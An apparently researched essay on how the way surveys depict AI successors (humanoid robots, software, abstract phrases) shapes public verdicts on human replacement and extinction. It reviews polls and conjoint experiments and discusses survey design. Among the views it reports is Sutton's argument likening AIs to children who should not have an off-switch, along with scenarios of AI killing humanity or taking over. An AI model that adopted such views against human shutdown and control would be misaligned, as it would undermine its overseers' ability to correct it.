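# How the Depiction of AI Successors in Surveys Shapes Judgments about Human Replacement and Extinction

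## What a survey about AI successors asks people to imagine

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI), or beings that grow out of it, could one day exist in humanity's place. Philosophers and engineers have argued about it since at least the 1980s. Researchers can also survey the public on whether such a future would be good, bad, acceptable or wrong. To give an answer, or verdict, respondents need some idea of the successor, the being or population that would exist after humanity and take its place. Nobody has ever met such a being, so the researchers have to supply the idea. They may write a vignette (a short scenario that respondents read before they answer), show a picture, use a label such as "advanced AI", or state what the successor can do. Everything researchers tell or show respondents about the successor is its depiction. A verdict may depend on this depiction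 as well as on what the respondent thinks about the end of humanity.

### Replacement, extinction and handover

Replacement, or succession, means that humanity ceases to exist or gives up its place, and a successor continues. The word "extinction" is a poor fit because it doesn't specify whether there is a successor. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, whatever follows, from final extinction, in which it dies out forever and leaves no successor. If humans die out forever and intelligent machines carry on, that is terminal extinction but not final extinction.

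Torres adds the term "normative extinction" for cases where successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The example is an AI that has a badly chosen goal, kills everyone and then makes paperclips. Humanity would have a successor, but many people who hope for successors would consider this as bad as having none.

These distinctions matter for the wording of survey questions. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people who say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things. One may want our species to survive, while the other counts any suitable descendants as "humanity", including non-biological ones, and may even favor replacing *Homo sapiens* with them. *'Humanity'*, a paper on the value of humanity and its extinction, notes that philosophers also use the word in many ways without clear agreement.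 Researchers therefore learn rather little about respondents' views on replacement when respondents tick "human extinction would be very bad". Torres also separates the process of going extinct, with its suffering and early deaths, from the state of being extinct. Someone who objects only to the deaths might not object to a replacement in which nobody dies early.

In a different view, "handoverism", humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that she often met this view among people working on AI in San Francisco. It became a public dispute in late November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, 2026) reported that industry leaders disagreed over whether humans should step aside. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against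 a handover or a loss of human control, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Amanda Castro, 2026).

People survive a handover but lose the power to decide, whereas in replacement they are gone or have given up their place to someone else. If a survey item refers loosely to AI "taking over", respondents can judge either scenario, and the researcher cannot tell which they had in mind.

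| Scenario | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Normative extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nobody follows | Yes | Yes | No, because there is no successor |
| Humans die out and conscious machines continue | Yes | No | Only for someone who requires more than consciousness |
| Humans die out and machines without consciousness continue | Yes | No | Yes, for someone who thinks successors ought to be conscious |
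| Humans survive and AI makes the decisions | No | No | No |

### Who wants succession, and why the public matters

People defend AI succession on different grounds. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) Torres quotes, expected our "artificial progeny" to displace us and was cheerful about it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the sacrifice to us is fairly small, and that replacing our species with artificial creatures who live better lives may be one way to do so. Google co-founder Larry Page sees digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution.

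Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on machine learning, considers succession inevitable and says we should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In a press essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Shiller's argument requires successors whose lives go well, while Sutton's relies more on their intelligence and on our having no right to hold them back. Respondents would therefore be judging Shiller's case if a vignette described happy machines, and something closer to Sutton's if it described the machines only as brilliant.

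Opponents disagree among themselves too. Torres objects to the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* under any successor. The essay *why i am not a successionist* bases its objection on ancestry. Its author is content that humans evolved from apes, but objects to an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. The author objects because the llamas are not the chimps' descendants, and would still object even if the llamas' world contained more total well-being. The author does allow that a worthy AI successor is worth building if human extinction is nearly inevitable anyway.

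Both camps make claims about what ordinary people want. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) writes that virtually none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want AI or any other digital posthumans to take over. This is rhetoric, not a survey result, but Torres uses it to question the legitimacy of a tiny group deciding everyone's future. Teslo likewise asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Torres also reports the other side's reply, that people reject a posthuman future only because nobody has explained it to them and would come to accept it once they understood it, but finds this very doubtful.

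A good survey could test that reply, but "explaining the vision" to respondents means choosing a depiction, and a careless survey could appear to confirm the reply. Polling on handover cannot test the reply. Connor Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public, but that claim is about a future in which humans are still around.

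### A robot, a program or a phrase

A survey can depict an AI successor in three main ways. It can show a humanoid robot with a face, hands and perhaps a voice. It can describe software that runs in a data center and has no body. Or it can use an abstract description, such as "advanced AI" or "beings more intelligent than us", and leave respondents to imagine the rest. Philosophers who write about succession also choose among these depictions, usually without mentioning it.

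Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) depicts AI successors as humanlike robots. Lavazza and Vilaça do not want humans to disappear. They propose the robots as a fallback for a slow catastrophe, such as irreversible climate change or a run of incurable epidemics, in which humanity sees its end coming and has time to prepare heirs. They took the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot companion take the place of her sick daughter. Each heir would likewise observe one human being and reproduce that person's posture, voice, knowledge, affections and tastes. An algorithm would help decide which human traits to pass on, and antisocial ones could be left out. The reader of this paper therefore imagines something like a better-behaved neighbor, largely because the heirs have human form.

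*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes in detail what minds that run as software could be like. It discusses how humans could coexist with them and takes no position on replacement. Anyone with enough hardware could copy these minds exactly, and their numbers could grow exponentially. They might think thousands of times faster than we do, perhaps millions. An owner could delete one and immediately run a copy of the newest edition in its place. Engineers might design them to feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. A survey respondent looking at a photograph of a friendly robot would think of very little of this.

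Abstract descriptions are common in the debate itself. Shiller's "artificial creatures with better lives" and Page's "digital life" don't indicate what the successors would look like. Teslo has heard people say they could accept the end of humanity as long as "something better" followed it. That phrase is as much a depiction as a photograph is, and it settles part of the question in advance, because anyone who accepts that the successor is better only has to decide whether that is enough to make humanity's end acceptable.

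None of this covers successors who used to be human. Torres complained in October 2026, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, that the label "AI successionism" hides a different proposal with more support in Silicon Valley. Under that proposal, humans would merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and the posthumans who took over would be transformed versions of us. AI successionists, as Torres uses the term, want autonomous machines built from scratch to displace us, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres thinks our species would die out either way. Some people who want transformation say that ordinary humans could live on alongside the posthumans, but Torres finds this "coexistence view" implausible. A survey question that mentions only AI leaves out the proposal to transform humans, and a study would have to test whether people judge successors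 continuous with humans differently.

### Minds, feelings and interests

Most of the research relevant to these depictions is about mind perception in machines, meaning the mental capacities that people attribute to them. Researchers usually divide these capacities into agency, which covers planning and acting, and experience, which covers feeling. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Whether a machine is sentient doesn't depend on what people perceive, so they may see feelings in a robot that has none or fail to see them in a program that has them.

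Giving a being moral consideration means counting its interests for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom say that machines with moral status would be more than tools, and that their interests could matter in their own right. They assume that suitably built AI could be conscious, but add that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. A respondent who doubts that an AI feels anything might therefore still grant it moral consideration because it has goals of its own.

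A person can believe that an AI deserves moral consideration and still not want it to replace humanity. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but also that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. Findings about moral consideration are therefore only indirect evidence about attitudes toward replacement.

### Two routes from depiction to verdict

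A depiction might change a verdict in two ways. Both are hypotheses, since direct experiments on replacement are lacking.

A survey's depiction of an AI successor may change the kind of mind people attribute to it. A face or a voice could lead respondents to attribute more feeling to the successor. They might then give its interests more weight and see a world full of such beings as less empty. The philosophical debate shows at least that this reasoning is coherent. Lavazza and Vilaça say that heirs should be sentient or rational, but concede that robots without sentience would preserve only part of what is valuable in the human world. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a published commentary, doubts that they would preserve much. It asks readers to imagine extra years of life as a sleepwalker who acquires extraordinary skills but is aware of nothing, and predicts that few would want those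 years. It argues that the reasons for creating heirs would be much stronger if the heirs were conscious.

In this exchange, the verdict depends heavily on whether a machine is conscious. Philosophers can simply specify this, but survey respondents may have to guess from the machine's appearance. Whether those guesses affect their verdicts in the same way is an empirical question.

The other way a depiction can affect judgments is by changing how threatening or alien the successor seems. Sutton's "children" and Torres's "invasive species" can both describe machines that take humanity's place, but respondents would probably react differently to the two phrases. Threat and alienness are different, though. The llamas in the essay against successionism are gentle and good, and the author still does not want them in charge. A digital copy of a ruthless human would be familiar but dangerous. A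 study that measures only fear would miss objections like the one to the llamas.

A single depiction can also affect verdicts through both routes in opposite directions. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds might enjoy lives far happier than ours, which should make verdicts less harsh if the first hypothesis is right. They could also outnumber us within a short time and drive wages below what a human needs to survive, which should make verdicts harsher if the second is right. If a researcher describes both features and verdicts barely change, the depiction may have had no effect, or two effects that cancelled out. To tell which, the researcher would also have to ask what kind of mind respondents thought the successor had, how dangerous they thought it was and how foreign it felt to them.

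### Manufacturing a verdict

Researchers manufacture a verdict when they report as public opinion an answer that another fair depiction would have reversed. Suppose, using invented figures, that 58 percent of respondents who read about a lifelike humanoid robot call replacement acceptable, but only 35 percent of those who read about software in a data center do. A team that used only the robot could announce that most people accept being replaced by AI, and a team that used only the software could announce that most people reject it. Both would have manufactured a verdict, though perhaps unintentionally, since they may just have used the first image that came to mind. If the figures were 20 and 12 percent, the effect of the depiction would still be worth reporting, but a majority would have withheld approval in both cases, so the headline would be the same.

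## Choosing which judgment to measure and how to ask for it

A headline such as "most people accept being replaced by AI" can mislead even when every depiction of the AI gives the same figure, because "Is replacement bad?" combines several questions. Replacement ends human history and leaves the world to another kind of being, and people may also die in it or have no say in it. A respondent can object to any of these and be indifferent to the rest.

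### What a respondent may object to

One person may call extinction bad because of the deaths. Another, as Torres notes, may object mainly because future people would never exist. They may also differ in what they think of the AI that replaces humanity. A researcher who averages their answers learns only that respondents consider replacement bad. If the average changes with the depiction of the AI, the researcher cannot tell which of these views changed.

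Researchers can separate the objections by describing two futures that differ in one respect and asking whether one is worse and by how much. The pairs below are examples and have not been validated as survey items.

| Objection | Same in both futures | Question that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | Nobody suffers, nobody has any more children, and the same AIs follow | In one future everyone lives to old age. In the other everyone dies painlessly on a single day. Is the second worse? |
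| The manner of it | Everyone lives to old age, and the same AIs follow | In one future people freely decide to have no more children. In the other the AIs make them infertile without asking. Is the second worse? |
| The human future is lost | Everyone alive today lives to old age, and the same AIs thrive | In one future humans live on beside the AIs for a million years. In the other today's humans are the last. Is the second worse? |
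| What follows has little worth | Humanity ends in the same peaceful way | In one future AIs that enjoy their lives follow us. In the other nobody does. Is the second worse? |

The pair on manner covers only consent, so violence and speed need their own pairs. Speed is hard to isolate because humans survive nine hundred years longer in a replacement that takes a thousand years than in one that takes a hundred. A respondent who prefers the slower replacement may simply want humans to last longer. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the date the last human dies and varying when the decline begins.

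People may also regret the loss of a human future for two different reasons. They may regret the happy lives that nobody will live, or they may want humanity itself to go on. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, separated these by asking people to compare a long history with fewer people alive at any time and a short history with more. In one example, a million people live at any time for 300,000 years, or a billion live at any time for 300 years. People preferred the longer history even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same. This preference could matter a great deal for judgments about replacement, because happy successors might make up for lost happiness but can't satisfy a wish for humanity to continue unless the respondent counts them as part of humanity.

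The evaluative word in a survey question needs the same care. "Good" and "bad" can describe an outcome, while "right" and "wrong" describe what somebody does. If an asteroid ended humanity, that could be bad without anyone having acted wrongly. Conversely, a person might think an AI civilization would be better than ours but that it would be wrong for a company to impose one. "Acceptable" is less precise than either pair, since some respondents will take it to mean "morally permissible" and others "something I could put up with".

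### How bad people find extinction when no successor follows

Psychologists have measured some of these objections for human extinction, in scenarios that mention no successor. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people from the British public, the US public and British students. Their first study asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78 percent answered that it would be bad. The researchers had not told these respondents what the future would be like, but the better they expected it to be, the worse they considered extinction, with a correlation of 0.51.

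The main experiments tested a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly all the deaths come with the step from peace to the smaller war, but only the step from 99 to 100 percent removes humanity's future. Parfit thought this second step made the greater difference and predicted that most people would disagree.

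Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations of its own. They also left the cause of the catastrophe open and lowered the death toll from 99 percent to 80 percent so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 and 100 percent dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

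Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. The control version was the plain comparison. In the animals version, the catastrophe struck zebras, and in the sterilization version, it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The salience version kept the deaths but reminded participants to consider long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people but not from losing everyone. In the utopia version, a surviving humanity would go on for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

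| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Animals | 44.3% | 34.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilization | 46.6% | 28.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Salience | 50.3% | 39.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.*

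As Parfit predicted, fewer than a quarter of the British and US public found extinction uniquely bad in the control version. Schubert and colleagues infer that most people think of the immediate victims. When the researchers replaced the deaths with sterilization, the British share doubled. The US share rose by only ten points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.059), so the sterilization result is the least secure.

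The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, and the share left out varied. Among British respondents, it was 17 percent in the control version and 22 percent in the salience version. Counting everyone lowers the British shares to roughly 19 percent for control, 39 percent for salience and 67 percent for utopia, but the pattern is the same.

Researchers who borrow the utopia version for a study of AI successors would be changing several things at once. It describes a wonderful future, draws attention to the long term, and adds that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". A successor might preserve that knowledge. It might also inherit the wonderful future, in which case respondents would be comparing a human utopia with a successor's utopia rather than with nothing. The 77 percent figure therefore does not predict how many people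 would find replacement uniquely bad.

The last column of the table covers 71 people whom the researchers recruited through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through groups concerned with existential risk. All of them named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Most found extinction uniquely bad in both versions, and the difference between the versions was not significant. Views may be steadier among people who have already thought hard about the subject, but the two groups were small, and so many people given the control version found extinction uniquely bad that the share had little room to rise. These participants also compared painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half of humanity and is followed by recovery and a long future. They said which they would rather prevent, which political party they would support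 and what governments should do. Because only the catastrophe involves suffering, concern for victims can't easily explain a preference for preventing extinction. A natural next experiment would repeat this comparison with an AI successor added to the painless extinction.

### Changing the scenario and arguing the case

In his own blog post on *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that lay views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". He suspects that small changes in wording have an especially large effect here because the questions are hard and most people have never considered them.

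*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result, from five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and people thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention deserved the very highest priority. Both figures are US medians, according to a later version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. When the researchers offered reasons for giving prevention more weight, people's judgments of its relative importance hardly changed.

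One explanation is that the two teams measured different judgments. Schubert and colleagues asked how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe we could survive, while Coleman and colleagues asked how much it matters compared with other problems. A person can believe that extinction is uniquely bad and still rank health care above it, because a 5 percent chance of extinction seems too low to make it a priority. The form of the priority question probably matters too. Americans in Schubert's opening study rated work on extinction risk as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale. That seems to show more urgency than setting the threshold for priority at six times the estimated risk.

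The two teams also intervened differently. The utopia version changed the facts of the case, so a different judgment there doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. An argument keeps the facts the same and tries to change how much weight people give them. The salience version doesn't fit this account well, because it mostly reminded participants of things they could have worked out for themselves, yet it still doubled the share in both countries. Neither paper tests this, but perhaps a reminder works on people who have overlooked something, while an argument fails with people who have already considered it.

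Describing an AI successor differently is more like changing the scenario than giving an argument for replacement. Respondents who resist arguments for succession might still change their verdicts if the successor were a program instead of a robot. This distinction matters for the claim that the public would accept a posthuman future once somebody explained it. If verdicts softened only after respondents read about appealing successors, this would show that people prefer such successors, but it would not show that arguments for succession had persuaded them.

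### Questions that presuppose what they ask

In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent said they were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press pointed out that the wording assumed AI could end humanity, and that respondents had just answered two other questions, one on AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

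YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question on intelligence and moved the one about profound risks further down. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI with eight other possible causes and let people call each one impossible. Only those who did not call it impossible for AI to end humanity were asked how concerned they were. Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, the same total as before, while 10 percent said AI could not possibly end humanity.

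This is reassuring about that particular question, but YouGov made all its changes at once and also surveyed a slightly different population, so two changes could have cancelled each other out. Naming a cause also seemed to raise concern in the poll. Early on, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although nuclear war is only one way humanity could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people treat a specific event as more likely than the general one that includes it. A vivid story about AI successors could raise concern in the same way.

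Wording does not always matter. In the same poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to three versions of a question about pausing AI development for six months. Support was 57 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with the supporters' argument and 60 percent with arguments from both sides. The answers may have held steady because it is much easier to have an opinion on a six-month pause than on human extinction.

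Total concern about AI ending the human race has also ended up close to where it began, although YouGov recorded a rise during 2025. In its latest poll, of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) found 18 percent very concerned, 27 percent somewhat, 22 percent not very and 16 percent not at all, with 18 percent unsure. In another 2026 survey, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned.

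None of these figures shows how good or bad people think replacement would be. Concern depends on how likely people think an event is as well as how bad they think it would be, so an unconcerned respondent may consider the end of humanity impossible, or may not mind it. The phrase "end of the human race" also doesn't specify whether the AI continues afterwards. Polls about likelihood don't measure approval either, since people can expect an outcome whether they dread it or welcome it. This applies to the finding that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, which Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reported after Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults.

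A researcher can avoid suggesting AI at all. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. This shows what people already have in mind, but they need a scenario to judge replacement. YouGov's filter is also a poor fit for questions about replacement. People who think AI could never replace us can still judge whether it would be bad, and filtering them out would exclude views that may differ from everyone else's. It is better to ask everybody for a judgment and to ask separately how likely they think the scenario is.

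### Statements, scales and "not sure"

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, so the agree/disagree items "replacement by AI would be acceptable" and "replacement by AI would be unacceptable" could both attract too much agreement. An item can also be ambiguous, even to experts. Torres and co-workers invited philosophers to take a survey of about 50 questions, which included the item "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* pointed out that this could mean such a world would be better than nothing or better than a world with humans in it, and a person could accept the first claim but reject the second.

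Another item combined a prediction with an evaluation. It stated that extinction would probably result from a series of "bad decisions and incompetent actions" rather than a single event. A commenter objected that someone who welcomes extinction might agree that many decisions will cause it but deny that they are bad. Asking respondents whether they agree that "AI will replace humanity because we failed to control it" would cause the same problem.

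Sometimes one question covers two outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, contains three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers therefore don't distinguish researchers who expect humans to die out from those who expect them to survive without power, which is the difference between replacement and handover. On one of these questions, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The organizers of an event at Harvard put an adapted version of it to their audience, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60 percent range before the event. The paper attributes the gap to several likely causes, including an audience that had chosen to come, an added phrase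 in the question, answer ranges instead of free numbers, and the two years between the surveys. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap reflects a difference in belief.

A response scale can confuse people even when the question is simple. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, had respondents rate possible risks as good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. For the potential extinction of humanity, 66 percent answered "good" and 23 percent "bad". Taken literally, these 23 percent think extinction is a bad reason to hold back. But the "bad" share was between 22 and 24 percent for all six risks, while for the six benefits it ranged from 13 to 23 percent. Some respondents may have chosen "bad" because extinction is bad, while others may favor development and reject every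 reason against it. The scale doesn't separate these two groups, so a study of replacement should avoid any scale on which people who strongly object could choose either end.

Excluding "not sure" answers can turn a minority into a majority. In YouGov's 2026 figures, 45 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race and 38 percent were not. Without the unsure respondents, the concerned share rises to 54 percent. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) calculate agreement this way in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, so their percentages are not directly comparable with YouGov's.

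Uncertainty is likely to be even greater for questions about what the successor is. In the same 2026 poll, 27 percent were not sure whether AI systems will become conscious, and 46 percent were not sure whether humans would be able to know. Without a "not sure" option, these people have to guess, and a friendly face or a cold phrase in the depiction may then sway their answer. A study that offers the option may lose a third of its answers, but it can follow up with "which way do you lean?" to record both the uncertainty and the leaning.

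### Why choosing a successor is not accepting one

In a forced choice, respondents must pick one of the options shown. Researchers like the format because it makes people weigh features against each other instead of giving everything the same middling score. Ladak, Harris and Anthis used it in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* for a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between profiles with randomly varied features. In a similar experiment on replacement, respondents might see two possible successors, one with a humanlike body and one without, and choose which should take humanity's place.

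Suppose a respondent's opinion of each successor is a number, positive if the successor is acceptable and negative if it is not. Someone who rates the embodied successor at −2 and the other at −6 rejects both, and someone who rates them at +6 and +2 accepts both, but each would choose the embodied one. If 80 out of 100 respondents choose the embodied successor, the number who accept replacement by it could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Surveying more people would not help, because choosing between successors doesn't show whether a respondent accepts either one.

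Schubert and colleagues' main question was also a forced choice. Most participants said that the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent dying was the greater one, but 78 percent in the opening study had called extinction bad outright, so this answer doesn't mean that people hardly mind extinction. A study of successors also needs to measure whether respondents find replacement acceptable at all. It can ask them to rate each successor separately as acceptable or unacceptable, or add a third option to the forced choice, such as "neither should replace us". But if 90 percent choose the third option, only the remaining 10 percent reveal which features they prefer, and these are the people least opposed to replacement. Separate ratings avoid this loss and can accompany the forced choice.

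### No direct study of replacement so far

No published study appears to have asked the general public directly whether it would be acceptable or bad for AI to replace humanity, or to have randomly varied the successor described. The psychologist Lucius Caviola, who co-authored both baseline papers, would be an obvious person to have run such a study. His publication list includes work up to 2025 on extinction, digital minds and population ethics (the study of how to value lives that may or may not come about), but nothing on replacement by AI. An unpublished or very recent study may exist.

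The survey of philosophers came close. Its invitation raised the question of what to think if "a new species of humans" replaced us. Torres explained in the comments that most items assumed extinction without successors, while others concerned *Homo sapiens* turning into a posthuman species. Because these successors would descend from us, the survey would have shown little about how people judge replacement by machines built from scratch. We found no published results.

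Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists whether they agreed with a related statement, that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities. About 47 percent disagreed and 22 percent agreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed. Effective altruists are far from representative of the public, and many have read the philosophical arguments. The statement is also not about humans disappearing, so a person could agree with it and still think replacement would be a disaster, or disagree only because they doubt that a digital mind will ever feel anything.

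## Giving the successor a body: humanoid robots, machine-like robots and no body

No direct study of replacement is available, so the evidence about bodies comes from research on how wrong people think it is to harm an AI with a body compared with one without. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) is the most detailed study, and it uses a forced-choice conjoint experiment. Because participants had to choose between AIs, the results show which ones people would rather spare, but not whether they think it wrong to harm any of them.

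### What a body added in the conjoint experiment

The researchers recruited 1,163 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific. They told participants that people tend to think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock, and that they wanted to know how wrong it would be to harm various "artificial beings". They defined the term to include robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems, now or in the future.

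Each participant then made 13 choices. In each, a table described two artificial beings side by side, and the participant picked the one that it would be "more morally wrong for you to harm". The experiment had 11 features, but to keep the tables short, the researchers randomly selected seven for each participant and used those seven in all 13 choices. The levels of these features changed at random from one choice to the next. Most ran from "not at all" through "somewhat" to "to a great extent". For the body, the levels were no physical body, a robot-like physical body and a human-like physical body. Participants saw only these verbal descriptions, without pictures.

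From the choices the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each level of each feature. This is the change in the probability that people choose a being when one of its features moves from a baseline to another level, averaged over everything else that varied, including the features of the being next to it. For a human-like body it is simply

effect = (share of human-like beings chosen) − (share of bodiless beings chosen).

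Subtracting the result for one body type from the result for another is a fair comparison because each being's traits were assigned at random. Beings with human-like bodies were therefore, on average, no more cooperative or talkative than beings without bodies.

Compared with having no body, a robot-like body raised a being's chance of being chosen by 6.6 percentage points, and a human-like body raised it by 15.9. People chose between two beings each time, so the average being was chosen half the time. Since the three kinds of body came up equally often, people chose bodiless beings roughly 43 percent of the time, robot-like ones 49 percent and human-like ones 58 percent. Changing a robot-like body to a human-like one added more (9.3 points) than giving a bodiless being a robot-like body, which suggests that people care more about human shape than physical presence.

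| Feature, at its highest level | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body (against no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligent "to a great extent" (against "somewhat") | 8.4 |
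| Robot-like body (against no body) | 6.6 |

*Effects in Ladak and colleagues' experiment. The baseline is "not at all" unless the table gives another. The remaining feature, purpose, favored social companions over other AIs by 8 to 12 points.*

The body is clearly not the largest influence. If the effects add up, respondents would usually favor a program with no body that expresses emotions to a great extent over a human-like robot that expresses none. A sentence about the successor's kindness may therefore affect a survey's results more than the choice of robot.

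Ladak and colleagues consider two explanations for the effect of the body. People may think something with a human shape has more of a mind, or they may favor whatever resembles their own group. The researchers think the first explanation is less likely, because the tables already contained signs of a mind, such as emotional expression. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a participant whose table included the body saw only six of the other ten features. About four in ten of these participants therefore read nothing about emotional expression and could have inferred it from the body. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the body mattered less to participants who also read about emotions.

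The researchers suggest that moral judgment, cooperation and the two emotional features did so well because people see AI as threatening and grant it moral consideration on condition that it means well. This is the paper's most relevant point for replacement. An AI that replaces humanity has, on the face of it, done the most threatening thing an AI could do, so its good intentions may affect people's judgments more than its appearance does.

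"Harm" can mean different things for a robot and a program, because kicking one and deleting the other are different acts. The researchers therefore asked 20 new participants how they understood the word and why they had chosen as they did. Most understood harm broadly, as physical or psychological damage, and gave reasons related to the AI rather than to a particular act. Nearly half had picked AIs whose features made them seem more human. Twenty people are enough to show that the question wasn't widely misunderstood, but some of the 15.9 points may still have come from participants picturing a blow to a body.

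### Robots against programs in other studies

An older experiment found that support for giving machines rights did not depend significantly on whether people read about "robots" or "AI programs" (p = 0.231). In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 online participants whether future machines should have each of 11 rights, such as the right to sue or to own assets. Support was low for every right except protection from cruelty. The lack of a difference between the two terms is surprising because, as Harris and Anthis (2021) point out in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, the word "robot" implies a humanoid to many people. The experiment was able to detect small effects, since calling the machines "fully autonomous" raised support slightly.

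The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Whether a machine can be physically harmed has little to do with whether it should own assets. Lima's participants also saw only one kind of machine, while Ladak's saw machines both with and without bodies, which may have prompted them to treat the difference as important. If a replacement survey shows each respondent several successors, the body will probably seem to matter more than if each sees only one, which is closer to Lima's design.

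Experiments with pictures of robots mostly suggest that looks matter. Dennis Küster and co-workers found that people considered it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one, according to Ladak and colleagues. Sari Nijssen and co-workers (2019) had participants decide whether to sacrifice an individual to save a group of people. The individual was a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. Accounts of the result differ. Harris and Anthis cite it as evidence that people give more moral consideration to robots that look human. *Feeling with a robot* reports that describing the individual in human-like terms made people less willing to sacrifice it, whatever it looked like. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a news release from Nijssen's university, also emphasizes the description, which presented the robot as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions.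 Both accounts could be right, since appearance and description could each have had an effect. But much of the effect may have come from the description rather than the humanoid picture.

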